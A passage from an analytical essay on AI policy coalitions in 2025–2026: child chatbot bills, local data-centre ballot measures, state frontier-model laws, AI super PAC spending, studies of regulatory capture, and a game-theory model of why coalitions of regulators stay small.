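Some senators voted yes but still wanted changes, so the unanimous vote was partly an agreement to keep the bill under consideration. Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, worried about the security of the data that age checks collect. Cruz, who had just introduced a rival bill based on family accounts managed by parents, said the GUARD Act still needed revision. The Software and Information Industry Association and the Electronic Frontier Foundation both opposed the bill, and the latter thought important definitions were still unclear.

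On 11 May, the GUARD Act joined the list of bills awaiting debate in the full Senate, according to wtfvote.us's page on the bill. The House version went to two committees on the day it was introduced. Neither chamber appears to have voted on the bill since.

The Kids Online Safety Act, which mainly covers online platforms such as social media, shows how a popular bill can stall at this stage. In August 2026, a Senate committee approved it by voice vote. Blumenthal then asked the full Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, the fastest route, but one Republican, Rand Paul, objected. Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate* reports that the House had already passed a different package by 266 votes to 117. That package included a version of the bill without its *duty of care*, which would require platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent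 certain harms. The Senate sponsors refused to accept it. The two chambers could not agree on the duty of care, although large majorities in both wanted to protect children online.

States moved faster on chatbots. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state chatbot-safety bills. She works for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that opposes bans and age checks, and she prefers parental controls and rules for documented harms. Several states passed such bills in 2026, but some of the new laws exempt most popular chatbots, according to WVIA's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026). Counting those laws as victories for a narrow demand would overstate how many children they protect.

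### Local votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Other trackers counted up to 46 measures because they classified them differently, but the results were similarly lopsided in every count.

The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than 1,000 people. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* explains that Harwood's measure would have required public hearings before the town approved large industrial projects. Voters rejected that extra procedure, which doesn't necessarily mean they would welcome a data centre.

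Many successful measures were narrow even within their subject. Some lasted only 180 days, and a common limit in the Midwest was 25 megawatts of electrical demand. But the Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard passed near-total or total bans, with 76% and 77% of the vote.

More than half of the measures began with citizens rather than elected officials, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). Jamil Davis, an organiser for Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, said that people he visited nearly always brought up utility bills and data centres. In Memphis, Black-led groups had campaigned against pollution from an xAI facility, and other communities worried about losing farmland. A secret ballot makes it easy for such people to combine, because they can vote the same way without meeting or agreeing on a reason. The campaigners, who have an interest in making their victory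 look improbable, say the industry and its allies outspent them by about 100 to 1. Still, the result suggests that the industry's spending had less effect here than it hoped.

The measures often can't stop projects that already have permission. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three developments, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expected to bring 38 gigawatts into service by 2027. The delayed capacity equals about 6% of that. OpenAI and Anthropic were looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts, and the smaller ones would fit under a 25-megawatt limit. National Law Review adds that owners of existing data centres might charge higher rents if new ones become harder to build. The votes gave residents more control over their land and electricity but didn't give anyone new power to inspect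 AI models.

Statewide limits were harder to win. In April, Maine's legislature passed a pause on permits for data centres of 20 megawatts or more, but Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed it, as Common Dreams' *Voters in 10 States Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities* (2026) reports. By November, at least 21 Maine municipalities had adopted similar restrictions, which the governor could not veto.

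### State laws on the most capable models

California's first attempt to regulate the most capable models, SB 1047, would have required developers to guard against catastrophic harm, be able to shut their models down, and hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 after pressure from the industry and prominent Democrats such as Nancy Pelosi.

Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, returned in 2025 with SB 53. The new bill required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protected whistleblowers. An intermediate draft would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed this before the final vote. Newsom signed the bill that September. Wiener had won disclosure rules after giving up most of the power to tell companies what their models must be able to do.

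New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The legislature passed it in June 2025 with support from both parties. That version would have banned companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to replace much of the text with rules closer to California's. The new version dropped the ban and cut the maximum fine to $3 million.

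The attempt to freeze state laws may have helped the RAISE Act. A political consultant who advised the freeze's opponents told Obsolete that the companies had made it harder for national Democrats to oppose state regulation. The bill's supporters had feared that New York's two senators would press Hochul to veto it, as Pelosi had pressed Newsom. Hochul signed a version of the bill, but she might have done so anyway.

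Both laws are broader than a rule about children's chatbots, since they combine safety plans with incident reports and cover many kinds of catastrophe, but they are far narrower than the Pro-Human Declaration. Their history partly fits the narrow view, because supporters removed demands until a governor would sign. It also partly fits the broad view, because the removed demands included the ones that would have constrained companies most.

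### Federal bills on the most capable models

In September 2026, senators from both parties were negotiating a larger bargain. Their draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, allowed the government to block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bargain resembled the vote trading that advocates of broad platforms recommend, since supporters of safety rules and supporters of overriding state laws would each get something. Two weeks later, the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

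Narrower federal bills did no better. In mid-September, three had no date for a vote: one from Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, to create a way to shut AI systems down, one from Sanders to ban superintelligence, and a safety bill from Hawley (Stanciuc 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that Hawley later called for companies to be liable for harm by recklessly designed AI agents. It also reports that he rejected proposals from AI executives that he said would exempt companies from competition law and let them help write the rules. Hawley and the executives both wanted regulation, but no bill could have satisfied both.

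Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that after the elections, on 9 November, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to take up a legislative package that dealt partly with data centres. The package combined changes to federal permits with protection for electricity customers, so senators who want faster construction and senators who want lower electricity bills could both support it. The vote is weak evidence that packages become law, because it only opened the way to amendments.

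### The cases compared

| Case | Demand | Members | Opponents | Type | Result by December 2026 | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze on state AI laws | Remove it from the budget bill | State officials of both parties, parents, artists, safety and civil-society groups | Cruz, Andreessen Horowitz, much of the industry | Blocking | Won, 99–1 | Any federal AI rule |
| GUARD Act | Ban companion chatbots for minors | Senators of both parties, parents, child-safety groups | Software industry, Electronic Frontier Foundation | Enacting | Passed committee 22–0, then stalled | Age checks for other AI systems |
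| Local data-centre measures | Limit or ban new sites | Residents, environmental and civil-rights groups | Developers, technology companies | Enacting, mostly to block construction | 40 of 41 votes favoured limits | Most approved projects, AI models themselves |
| California SB 53 | Safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Wiener, safety groups, Anthropic | Technology trade groups | Enacting | Law | Audits |
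| New York RAISE Act | Safety plans, incident reports | Legislators of both parties, safety groups | Technology trade groups | Enacting | Law, from January 2027 | Ban on unsafe releases, larger fines |
| Utah HB 286 | Safety and child-protection plans, incident reports | Fiefia and other legislators | White House | Enacting | Died in the state Senate | Nothing enacted |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal rules for large developers | Trahan and Obernolte at first, nine supportive organisations | State legislators opposed to preemption | Enacting | Under revision, without Obernolte's agreement | Preemption of stronger state laws, in the revision |

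### Other explanations for the wins

A new federal law has to get through a committee and a full vote in each chamber, and then past the president. If a bill had a 70% chance at each of those five stages, and the chances were independent, it would have a 17% chance of becoming law, because its opponents need to win only once. The stages aren't independent, since a bill that passes one chamber easily will often do well in the other, but the calculation still explains much of the table. The opponents of the freeze needed to win only one vote, while the GUARD Act's supporters have won one of the several they need.

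Once organisers or officials had put local measures on the ballot, the measures had to win only one popular vote. This may explain their success better than their modest demands do, since Hubbard's total ban passed as easily as many milder limits. In November, Ohio voters approved about 20 local restrictions on data centres. Meanwhile, a bipartisan bill to penalise developers whose chatbots encourage self-harm was stuck in a state House committee, along with seven other AI bills. The committee's Republican chair said none of them was ready, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*. The chatbot bill was narrow and addressed harm to sympathetic victims, but one legislator could hold it up.

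If this explanation is right, narrow AI measures should do better when campaigners can attach them to a bill that Congress must pass anyway. Limits on chip exports to China are a current test. Lau and colleagues report that by 1 December, Speaker Johnson and the Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries supported adding some limits to the annual defence bill.

Narrow rules may also win because they cost the industry less. The state chatbot laws with large exemptions fit this explanation, as do California's and New York's decisions to drop their most demanding provisions. The data-centre votes fit it less well, because AI companies badly need new sites and campaigned hard against the limits. But a 25-megawatt limit in one small city may cost a company little if the next city has none. A proper comparison would require estimates, made before each vote, of what the measure would cost the industry.

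Judging whether narrow demands do better also requires counting the bills that failed. By CCIA's count, only about 12% of the state AI bills of 2025 became law. If legislators introduced 100 narrow bills and 10 broad ones, and 12% of each became law, there would be about 12 new narrow laws and one broad one. Someone who looked only at the laws would conclude that narrow demands do far better, even though both kinds of bill passed at the same rate. Most failed bills get little attention outside their own state, so the published successes can't show whether narrow demands are more likely to win.

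Most of these cases came before the Democrats' strong results in November 2026, so those results can't explain them. Republicans controlled both houses of Congress when the Senate rejected the freeze and when the GUARD Act passed its committee. The elections could have affected the data-centre votes, since Democratic voters may have turned out in larger numbers. But the Democrat Sherrod Brown won Ohio's Senate race with 50% of the vote, while Urbana's ban got 76%. If Urbana had voted like the rest of the state and all of Brown's voters there had supported the ban, about half of the other voters would have had to support it too. Urbana is in a strongly Republican county, so the true share was probably higher.

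Opposition to data centres may have helped Democrats win, as well as benefiting from Democratic turnout. Brown called his opponent "the face of data centers", according to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026), and 56% of voters in a national exit poll said AI and data centres were a major or crucial factor in their choice for Congress.

### Which conditions each coalition met

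The conditions that should help narrow coalitions form fit these cases unevenly.

| Condition | Against the freeze | GUARD Act | Data centres | California and New York | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The demand names who must do what | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Not on state laws |
| Victims can describe the harm | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Groups had published their own reasons | Mostly | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |
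| Public records reveal whether companies comply | Not applicable | Partly | Yes | Partly | Not known |
| Nobody contradicts an important position | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Somebody gains enough to do the early work | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Opponents can't buy off an essential member | Barely | Not known | Mostly | Not known | Not known |

*"Not known" means that press coverage and official records leave the answer open.*

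State officials' reasons for opposing a freeze on state AI laws were already public in earlier laws, such as Tennessee's protection for musicians. Outsiders could check whether a chatbot discloses that it isn't human, but not everything it tells a child. In California, companies' safety plans are public, but their individual incident reports are exempt from public-records requests. A developer can offer a town lower taxes or a new park, but it can't easily strike a separate deal with every voter.

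In each case somebody was willing to do the early work, from Blackburn to the residents who organised local votes. That condition may be necessary, but it can't explain why some campaigns won and others stalled. The GUARD Act met most of the conditions that can be judged and still didn't reach a floor vote, so the conditions that bring a coalition together don't necessarily get its bill passed. The FRONTIER Act is more consistent with the list of conditions. Its authors disagreed about whether stronger state laws should survive, so they had no definite demand, and one side would have had to give up something it cared about.

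California and New York are counterexamples to the list. Both passed laws to prevent catastrophes that had no victims yet, at least in 2025. Their legislators may have responded to expert warnings rather than to victims, or to the chance to lead on a subject that Congress had left alone.

Such conditions are also easy to score generously once the result is known. The opponents of the freeze are scored "barely" on resisting a separate offer because Blackburn changed her mind. An observer scoring them on Sunday 29 June 2025, after she had accepted Cruz's terms, would have written "no".

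## Whether the group that pays sets the terms

Ted Cruz nearly split the opponents of the freeze by offering Marsha Blackburn an exemption. A donor who pays most of a coalition's bills may not have to offer anything to win over the other members, because they already depend on the money. Critical-mass theorists welcome such a donor, who can pay for a campaign that would otherwise never start, but critics of elite capture expect the donor to take control of the campaign.

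*The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), by the political scientist Megan Ming Francis, argues that a left-wing foundation, the Garland Fund, steered the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People away from its campaign against lynching and towards lawsuits over education. Those lawsuits prepared the way for the 1954 ruling against segregated schools, so the money helped win something of great value, though perhaps not what the association most wanted at the time. The funder's influence is hard to isolate, because one of the association's leaders sat on the foundation's board, and the Senate had blocked an anti-lynching bill in 1922, which gave the association its own reason to try something else.

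Donors usually pick groups that already agree with them, so agreement between a donor and a group says little about who influences whom. Cases where the two want different things, or where a group changes its position after getting the money, are more informative. There were a few such cases in AI politics in 2026.

### Who paid in the 2026 midterms

Much of the AI industry's election money went through *super PACs*, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the main pro-industry network, supports light federal rules that override state laws. Gage lists gifts of $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, and $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The super PAC had received $75.98 million by 14 October, according to Libnanews' *Democratic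 primacy of 2028*, so those gifts make up almost 99% of that total. Larger totals in the press, such as the $125 million in Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, may include pledges.

The rival Public First network wants stricter rules. Anthropic gave the network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Together, these gifts make up half of the $80 million that Scripps News reports the group had raised. Some of the other donors are anonymous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026).

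*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred Public First Action from spending Anthropic's gift on elections. This condition may restrict the group less than it seems to. If Public First Action had planned to spend $20 million of other donors' money on policy work, it could use Anthropic's money for that work and spend the other donors' $20 million on election ads.

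A third set of groups tried to make AI money a liability for candidates. Guardrails Alliance draws on AI-company employees, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors. Gage classes it with Tomorrow Together, a group led by Democratic campaign veterans.

| Network | Main donors | Super PAC spending on candidates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | $36.0 million | 41 of 48 candidates won |
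| Public First | Anthropic, its staff, anonymous donors | $26.8 million | 10 of 17 candidates won |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI-company employees, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Part of Gage's $44.4 million | Every general-election target lost |

*Compiled from Gage, PaidForPolitics and NDTV Profit. Two of Leading the Future's races were still uncalled.*

AI-focused super PACs spent $72.3 million up to 6 November, by Gage's count, with $44.4 million coming from groups that favour stricter rules and $27.9 million from the industry's side. But PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers*, which uses federal filings up to 11 November, lists $36.0 million for the industry side's Leading the Future committees alone. They spent $27.9 million supporting candidates and $8.2 million attacking one, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote the state's AI safety law. The tracker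 that Gage used may have left out the attacks. Adding them would bring the total to about $80.5 million, and the groups that favour stricter rules would still have spent more than the industry's side.

The networks' total budgets were larger. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports more than $63 million for Public First, according to the group itself, and at least $54 million for Leading the Future. These figures are hard to compare because money often passes through several organisations. For example, Leading the Future gave $47 million to other committees, so adding that to those committees' ad spending counts the same money twice. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts donors' contributions instead, and finds that AI companies, executives and investors on both sides gave more than $180 million.

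### Why the results don't show what the money did

Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of the time and Public First's 59%, but this is weak evidence that the industry won, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. According to Gage, it entered three competitive general-election races and lost them all, including a Senate race in South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. Two committees spent $4.8 million there on the Republican, Darline Graham, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

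A candidate's party predicted the result much better than the source of the money did. Gage names 13 general-election candidates backed by one of the two networks. All five Democrats won, and seven of the eight Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th district, for instance, the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, backed by Leading the Future, beat a Republican backed by Public First. Democrats gained seats across the country that year, reaching 260 in the House and taking nine Senate seats from Republicans, according to The National Memo's *Busted! In Midterm Aftermath, Trump's MAGA SuperPAC Is Almost Broke*.

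The national swing also makes the third group's perfect record less impressive. Gage counts 11 defeated targets, but Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together both opposed the Ohio senator Jon Husted, so the targets were ten people, nine of them Republicans. If each of those nine had a 90% chance of losing anyway, and the results were independent, all nine would lose about 39% of the time. A swing that hurts every Republican at once makes it more likely that all nine lose. The defeat of the tenth target, Jimmy Gomez of California, is a better sign that the attacks mattered, since a swing to Democrats doesn't explain why a Democrat lost, but he is only one candidate.

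Primaries, where the two networks spent most of their money, avoid this problem because the candidates belong to the same party. Public First's Democratic committee spent $15.0 million supporting Bores in his primary for a New York House seat, nearly twice what Leading the Future spent against him. He still lost 39% to 35%, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. The result doesn't show how either network's spending affected the vote. Bores might have lost by more without Public First's support, and nobody knows how he would have done if both networks had stayed away.

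Leading the Future may also influence legislators it never attacks. It reported $34 million in cash across its network shortly before the election, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). That is enough for about four more campaigns like the one against Bores, and no legislator can be sure she won't be a target. The cryptocurrency industry used the same strategy in 2024. But the threat works only if candidates expect the ads to hurt them more than publicity about the funders helps them. Sledge found that just 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races, and campaign-finance experts told him that the donors had noticed how unpopular AI had become.

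### What the donors got from the candidates

*Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One ad told Utah voters they could trust the Democrat Ben McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA", and another told Texans that the Republican Chris Gober was a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future's committees supported both men. Such ads can help a candidate win without committing him to anything on AI, so the donors have to hope that he is grateful or already agrees with them.

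Some recipients disagreed with their funders. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and then supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. McAdams called for federal guardrails, which could mean either the light national law that Leading the Future wants or something stricter. Jimmy Panetta of California, who benefited from nearly $600,000, sounded more like the donors when he talked about preserving American innovation.

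Donors who want to block a law need less from their candidates than donors who want to pass one, because 41 senators can stop most bills. A senator can help the industry by asking for another hearing or an amendment, without saying that she opposes regulation. Leading the Future could therefore get good value for its money even if most of its candidates never adopt its programme.

The donors also faced pressure from people who depended on them. Brockman had planned to give Leading the Future a second $25 million but withdrew when many OpenAI employees objected after the Bores race, NDTV Profit reports. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, said he would not give again. OpenAI's employees had no vote in Leading the Future, but they had leverage over Brockman because he needs them to keep working for him.

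Public First's relationship with Anthropic is harder to judge. Both agree that states should be free to pass strict laws, but Public First's founders might have taken that position without Anthropic's money. If Public First endorsed a bill that Anthropic opposed and Anthropic kept donating, that would be evidence against capture. It would be strong evidence of capture if Public First withdrew its endorsement after a call from Anthropic.

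### Influence outside elections

Donations are only one way to influence policy. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in early 2024, who most often named agenda-setting and direct advocacy as channels of influence. Ten experts also described what the paper calls academic capture, in which companies influence research by funding or hiring the people who do it. Nine mentioned companies' control over the information that policymakers receive. Seven thought that officials defer to AI companies because of their status, and seven mentioned the media. These counts don't measure how effective each channel is, and the interviews took place before either super PAC network existed.

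Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for such channels in the news. They drew up a list of 27 mechanisms from earlier research and media reports, then marked each one they found in 100 articles. They used 25 of the articles to check that the list worked and 75 from Reuters to measure how often each mechanism appeared. They found 249 instances, about 2.5 per article. The most common kinds were trying to shape public debate, often by arguing that regulation stifles innovation, and breaking existing laws or interpreting them contentiously.

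Counting evasion of copyright law as capture stretches the idea. A company that ignores the law is evading a rule, whereas a company that captures a regulator gets the rule changed or stops anyone from enforcing it. The distinction matters for coalitions because enforcement can remedy evasion, but remedying capture requires a different way of making decisions. Birhane and colleagues call their study descriptive and don't claim to measure how much capture occurs. Journalists also write more about conflicts than about routine meetings, so their articles may rarely mention the most effective lobbying.

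Written comments to federal agencies are a more systematic record. Some scholars fear that companies win by overwhelming officials with technical evidence. If so, their comments should contain a lot of it. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* with 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information on AI. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited and checked its output against comments they had labelled by hand. They then compared groups, controlling for comment length.

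| Who commented | Sources cited in a comment of typical length |
|---|---|
| Universities | 9.6 |
| Civil-society organisations | 9.3 |
| Government bodies | 8.6 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 |
| Businesses | 4.0 |
| Individuals | 2.5 |

*Calculated from Tran and colleagues' estimates.*

Businesses cited less than every other kind of organisation, and universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Businesses were no more likely than others to cite their own work. Just 38 commenters made 55% of all self-citations, and of these commenters, 13 were civil-society organisations and 10 were businesses. When businesses did cite their own research papers, 64% of those citations were to papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38.5% for universities.

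This counts against the idea that companies capture regulators by supplying most of the evidence in public comments, but it is a weaker guide to their overall influence. A company can explain its position in a private meeting or leave the detailed argument to its trade association. The latter would fit the finding that trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses. Officials may also take a company's unsupported statement about its own models more seriously than a well-sourced comment from a charity. Tran and colleagues cite research on 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the rule, so even a comment that an agency discusses may have no effect.

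The sample also leaves out most ordinary people. Tran and colleagues removed 10,452 comments of less than two pages, four-fifths of them from individuals, because such short comments rarely contain much evidence. A parent who wrote one paragraph about her son's chatbot would be left out, though her story might influence an official more than a list of references.

### What companies know and what they might accept

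Defenders of companies' involvement usually argue that companies know things nobody else does. An AI company can describe what an unreleased model did in testing, how long a proposed test would take and which safety measures failed. Without this knowledge, legislators may require a test that nobody can run.

But companies can supply information without deciding what the rule should be. The European Union invited them to help draft a code of practice for general-purpose AI. Birhane and colleagues cite an account in which the drafters weakened the text at each stage until its protections for human rights were optional. This is what capture would look like, although governments that wanted to attract AI companies may also have pushed for a weaker code.

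Some companies may also sincerely want rules that bind them. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, places its heaviest duties on companies that develop the most capable models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Those duties apply to Anthropic but not to most start-ups, so the law is a poor example of the "bootleggers and Baptists" pattern, in which a company profits from rules that others support on moral grounds.

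Anthropic's support for the law is weaker evidence that it would accept a costly rule. The company had already published a safety plan voluntarily, so the law changed little for Anthropic while holding its largest rivals to a similar standard. Support for a rule that forced Anthropic to delay a profitable model would be stronger evidence.

### Two California bills on outside checks

OpenAI and Anthropic have also backed two California bills on outside checks of AI systems, SB 813 and AB 1405. Since the two companies compete, neither can expect such a bill to hurt the other much. They more likely expect the bills to help the public, the whole industry or both.

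SB 813, as State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let private bodies certify AI models under state supervision, much as Dean Ball proposes. A developer with a certificate would have gained some protection from lawsuits over injuries its models caused. AB 1405, from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed a state register of AI auditors and standards for their conduct.

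The companies' interests could diverge from the public's over the protection from lawsuits. Suppose AI systems cause $100 million of harm a year, and courts make developers pay for 40% of it, which leaves victims to bear $60 million. If certified developers have to pay for only 20%, victims bear 80% of whatever harm remains. Victims are then better off only if certification reduces the harm to less than $75 million, but developers pay less in damages even if certification doesn't reduce the harm.

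A safety group could reasonably accept such a bargain if it thought the certifiers would be strict, while a lawyer who represents injured people could just as reasonably reject it. AB 1405 involves less conflict because honest auditors are useful both to the public and to a company that wants customers to trust its certificate.

The companies' support doesn't show which clauses they asked for. California publishes each version of a bill, and its committee analyses list registered supporters and opponents, so researchers can check whether the protection from lawsuits grew or shrank after companies got involved, and whether consumer groups got anything in exchange.

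### Ways to limit a funder's control

A coalition can protect itself by taking money from several donors. If one donor gives half of a campaign's $80 million, that donor can threaten to withdraw $40 million unless the campaign drops a demand. If ten donors give $8 million each, any one of them can withdraw only a tenth of the budget. This works only if the donors have different interests. Ten investors in the same AI company would probably object to the same demands, and so might donors who work there and own its shares.

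Disclosure helps outsiders more than members, who usually know who is paying. In a 2015 experiment, Ridout, Franz and Fowler found that attack ads from an unknown group worked better than the same ads from a candidate, but that naming the group's donors removed the advantage. Donors can avoid being named by putting another organisation between themselves and the ad. According to Bot Mutiny, Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

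To join the Democratic National Committee's official debates for the 2028 presidential primary, candidates must promise to denounce ads by super PACs and certain nonprofits that support them or attack their Democratic rivals. Libnanews notes that the rule can't stop anyone from advertising and doesn't cover ads that deal only with policy. An AI super PAC could therefore run ads praising a policy that only one of the candidates supports.

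Public money can help people take part who otherwise would not. When a consumer group makes a substantial contribution to a decision of California's utilities commission, the commission can order the utility to cover the group's costs. Customers then pay through their bills, so everyone who benefits contributes, as with lawyers' fees in a class action. A similar arrangement for AI rules could pay for a parents' group to hire its own engineer. But the body that hands out the money is also a funder with its own preferences. In 1975, Congress let the Federal Trade Commission pay for public participation, and critics complained that the money went mainly to groups that agreed with the commission's staff.

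Reserved votes have the best experimental support, though it comes from a very different setting. India reserves a share of village-council leadership posts for women, and officials in some states chose the villages at random. Chattopadhyay and Duflo reported in *Women as Policy Makers* (2004) that councils with a reserved post invested more in what women had asked for, such as drinking water. The law gave women the power to decide rather than only an invitation to a meeting.

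The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, reserves a third of its votes for each of its economic, social and environmental chambers, however much money their members have. Timber companies in the economic chamber therefore can't win a vote by recruiting more companies. Even so, Greenpeace International left in 2018 because it no longer trusted the certificate to protect forests.

If the parents, the teachers' union and the software company in the schools campaign each had a third of the votes, the company couldn't weaken the definition of pupils' data without persuading one of the others. It could still withdraw its lobbyist and its money the day after losing a vote. The parents and teachers would be safer if they kept enough of their own money to finish the campaign.

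## Whether coalitions last once formed

The software company in the schools campaign might leave even if nobody outvoted it. If the parents and teachers would carry on without it, the company could stop paying its lobbyist and still get the law it wanted. Every member faces this temptation, which grows as the coalition achieves more, because there is more to gain without contributing.

A coalition formed to stop a bill doesn't have to last long. The opponents of the freeze on state AI laws needed to stay together only until one Senate vote. But overseeing AI companies takes years, and much of the work starts after a law has passed.

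### When nobody wants to leave or join

Economists call a coalition *stable* if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Claude d'Aspremont and three co-authors introduced this test in 1983 to study cartels. A firm in a cartel sells less to keep the price up, while a firm outside can sell as much as it likes at the higher price. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Scott Barrett applied the test to treaties, since a country that doesn't sign a pollution treaty still gets the cleaner air.

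Suppose ten identical overseers, such as state regulators, each decide how much effort to put into inspecting AI companies. Each unit of effort makes AI systems safer everywhere, so it gives each of the ten regulators a benefit of 1. A regulator who puts in q units bears a burden of q²/2, so each extra unit adds more burden than the last.

A regulator who acts alone stops at one unit of effort, because she would lose more from further effort than she would gain. If all ten do this, each gains 10 and loses 0.5, for a net gain of 9.5. If they cooperate, they count the benefit to everyone and put in ten units each, so each gains 100 and loses 50, for a net gain of 50.

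But a regulator who leaves this group of ten does better still. She cuts her own effort from ten units to one. The other nine now count the benefit to nine regulators instead of ten, so they each cut their effort from ten units to nine. Total effort falls from 100 to 82, but the leaver's own effort now subtracts only 0.5 from her benefit, so she ends up with 81.5.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member who leaves would get |
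|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 21.5 | 15.5 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 29.5 | 21.5 |
| 10 | 50 | – | 81.5 |

No coalition larger than three is stable, because a member of a coalition of s gains (s − 1)(s − 3)/2 by leaving, which is positive whenever s is more than 3. In a coalition of three, a member gets 11.5 whether she stays or leaves, so she has no reason to leave. Each of the seven outsiders gets 15.5 and won't join, because she would get only 14 as the fourth member.

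That formula doesn't include the total number of regulators. With 100 of them, full cooperation would give each one 5,000, but the largest stable coalition would still have three members. Each member would get 101.5, compared with 99.5 if every regulator acted alone. Barrett concluded that self-enforcing treaties tend to attract many members only when cooperation adds little to what countries would do anyway. The number three depends on this example's costs and benefits, but the underlying problem is more general.

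### What keeps more members in

Members can pay outsiders to join. When a fourth regulator joins the other three, she loses 1.5 and each of them gains 2.5. If they each pay her 0.5, she loses nothing and they have 13.5 each. But any of the three could then leave and get 15.5 if the others carried on. Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco showed in 1993 that such payments enlarge a coalition only if some members have committed to staying. If the original three can't leave, they can pay three newcomers enough to stay and still come out ahead, but paying a fourth as well would use up everything they had gained.

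Penalties for leaving also work if they are large enough. A fine of 1.5 would hold four regulators together, but ten would need one of 31.5. Somebody has to impose the fine, and each member may hope that another will.

Another method is a threshold, under which the agreement takes effect only if all ten regulators sign. A regulator who refuses then gets 9.5 instead of 50, so she signs. The threat of ending the agreement is less convincing after it has started. If one regulator leaves, the other nine get 41.5 each by carrying on and only 9.5 by giving up, so she can expect them to carry on.

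The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, used all three methods. It took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals, had ratified it. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund paid poorer countries' costs. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined. The treaty's design was only part of the reason it succeeded, because substitutes for the chemicals were cheaper than many companies had feared.

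Members can also ask less of one another. If the ten regulators promise two units of effort each, they get 18 each, nearly twice what they would get alone. A regulator who breaks the promise while the others keep it gets 18.5. She gains only 0.5 by breaking it, instead of 31.5, so a little embarrassment might deter her.

Unequal stakes can help a coalition last, but usually only if some members pay others. Suppose one regulator gets a benefit of 10 from each unit of effort, perhaps because most AI companies are in her state. Acting alone, she puts in 10 units and ends up with 140, while the other nine regulators end up with 18.5 each. If she and one of the others cooperate, they put in 11 units each. She gets 239.5, but her partner gets −30.5 and so will refuse. If she paid her partner 60, both would be better off than when acting alone, so neither would gain by leaving.

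*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues) applies a similar idea to states. A great power might set and enforce AI safety standards to serve its own interests, and other countries would benefit. The paper warns that great powers acting separately may still provoke one another into a race. The ten regulators don't face this problem, because a regulator that does less takes nothing from the others. A company that skips safety work can take its rivals' customers, so companies have a stronger reason to leave a safety agreement than the table suggests.

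### A letter that cost little to sign

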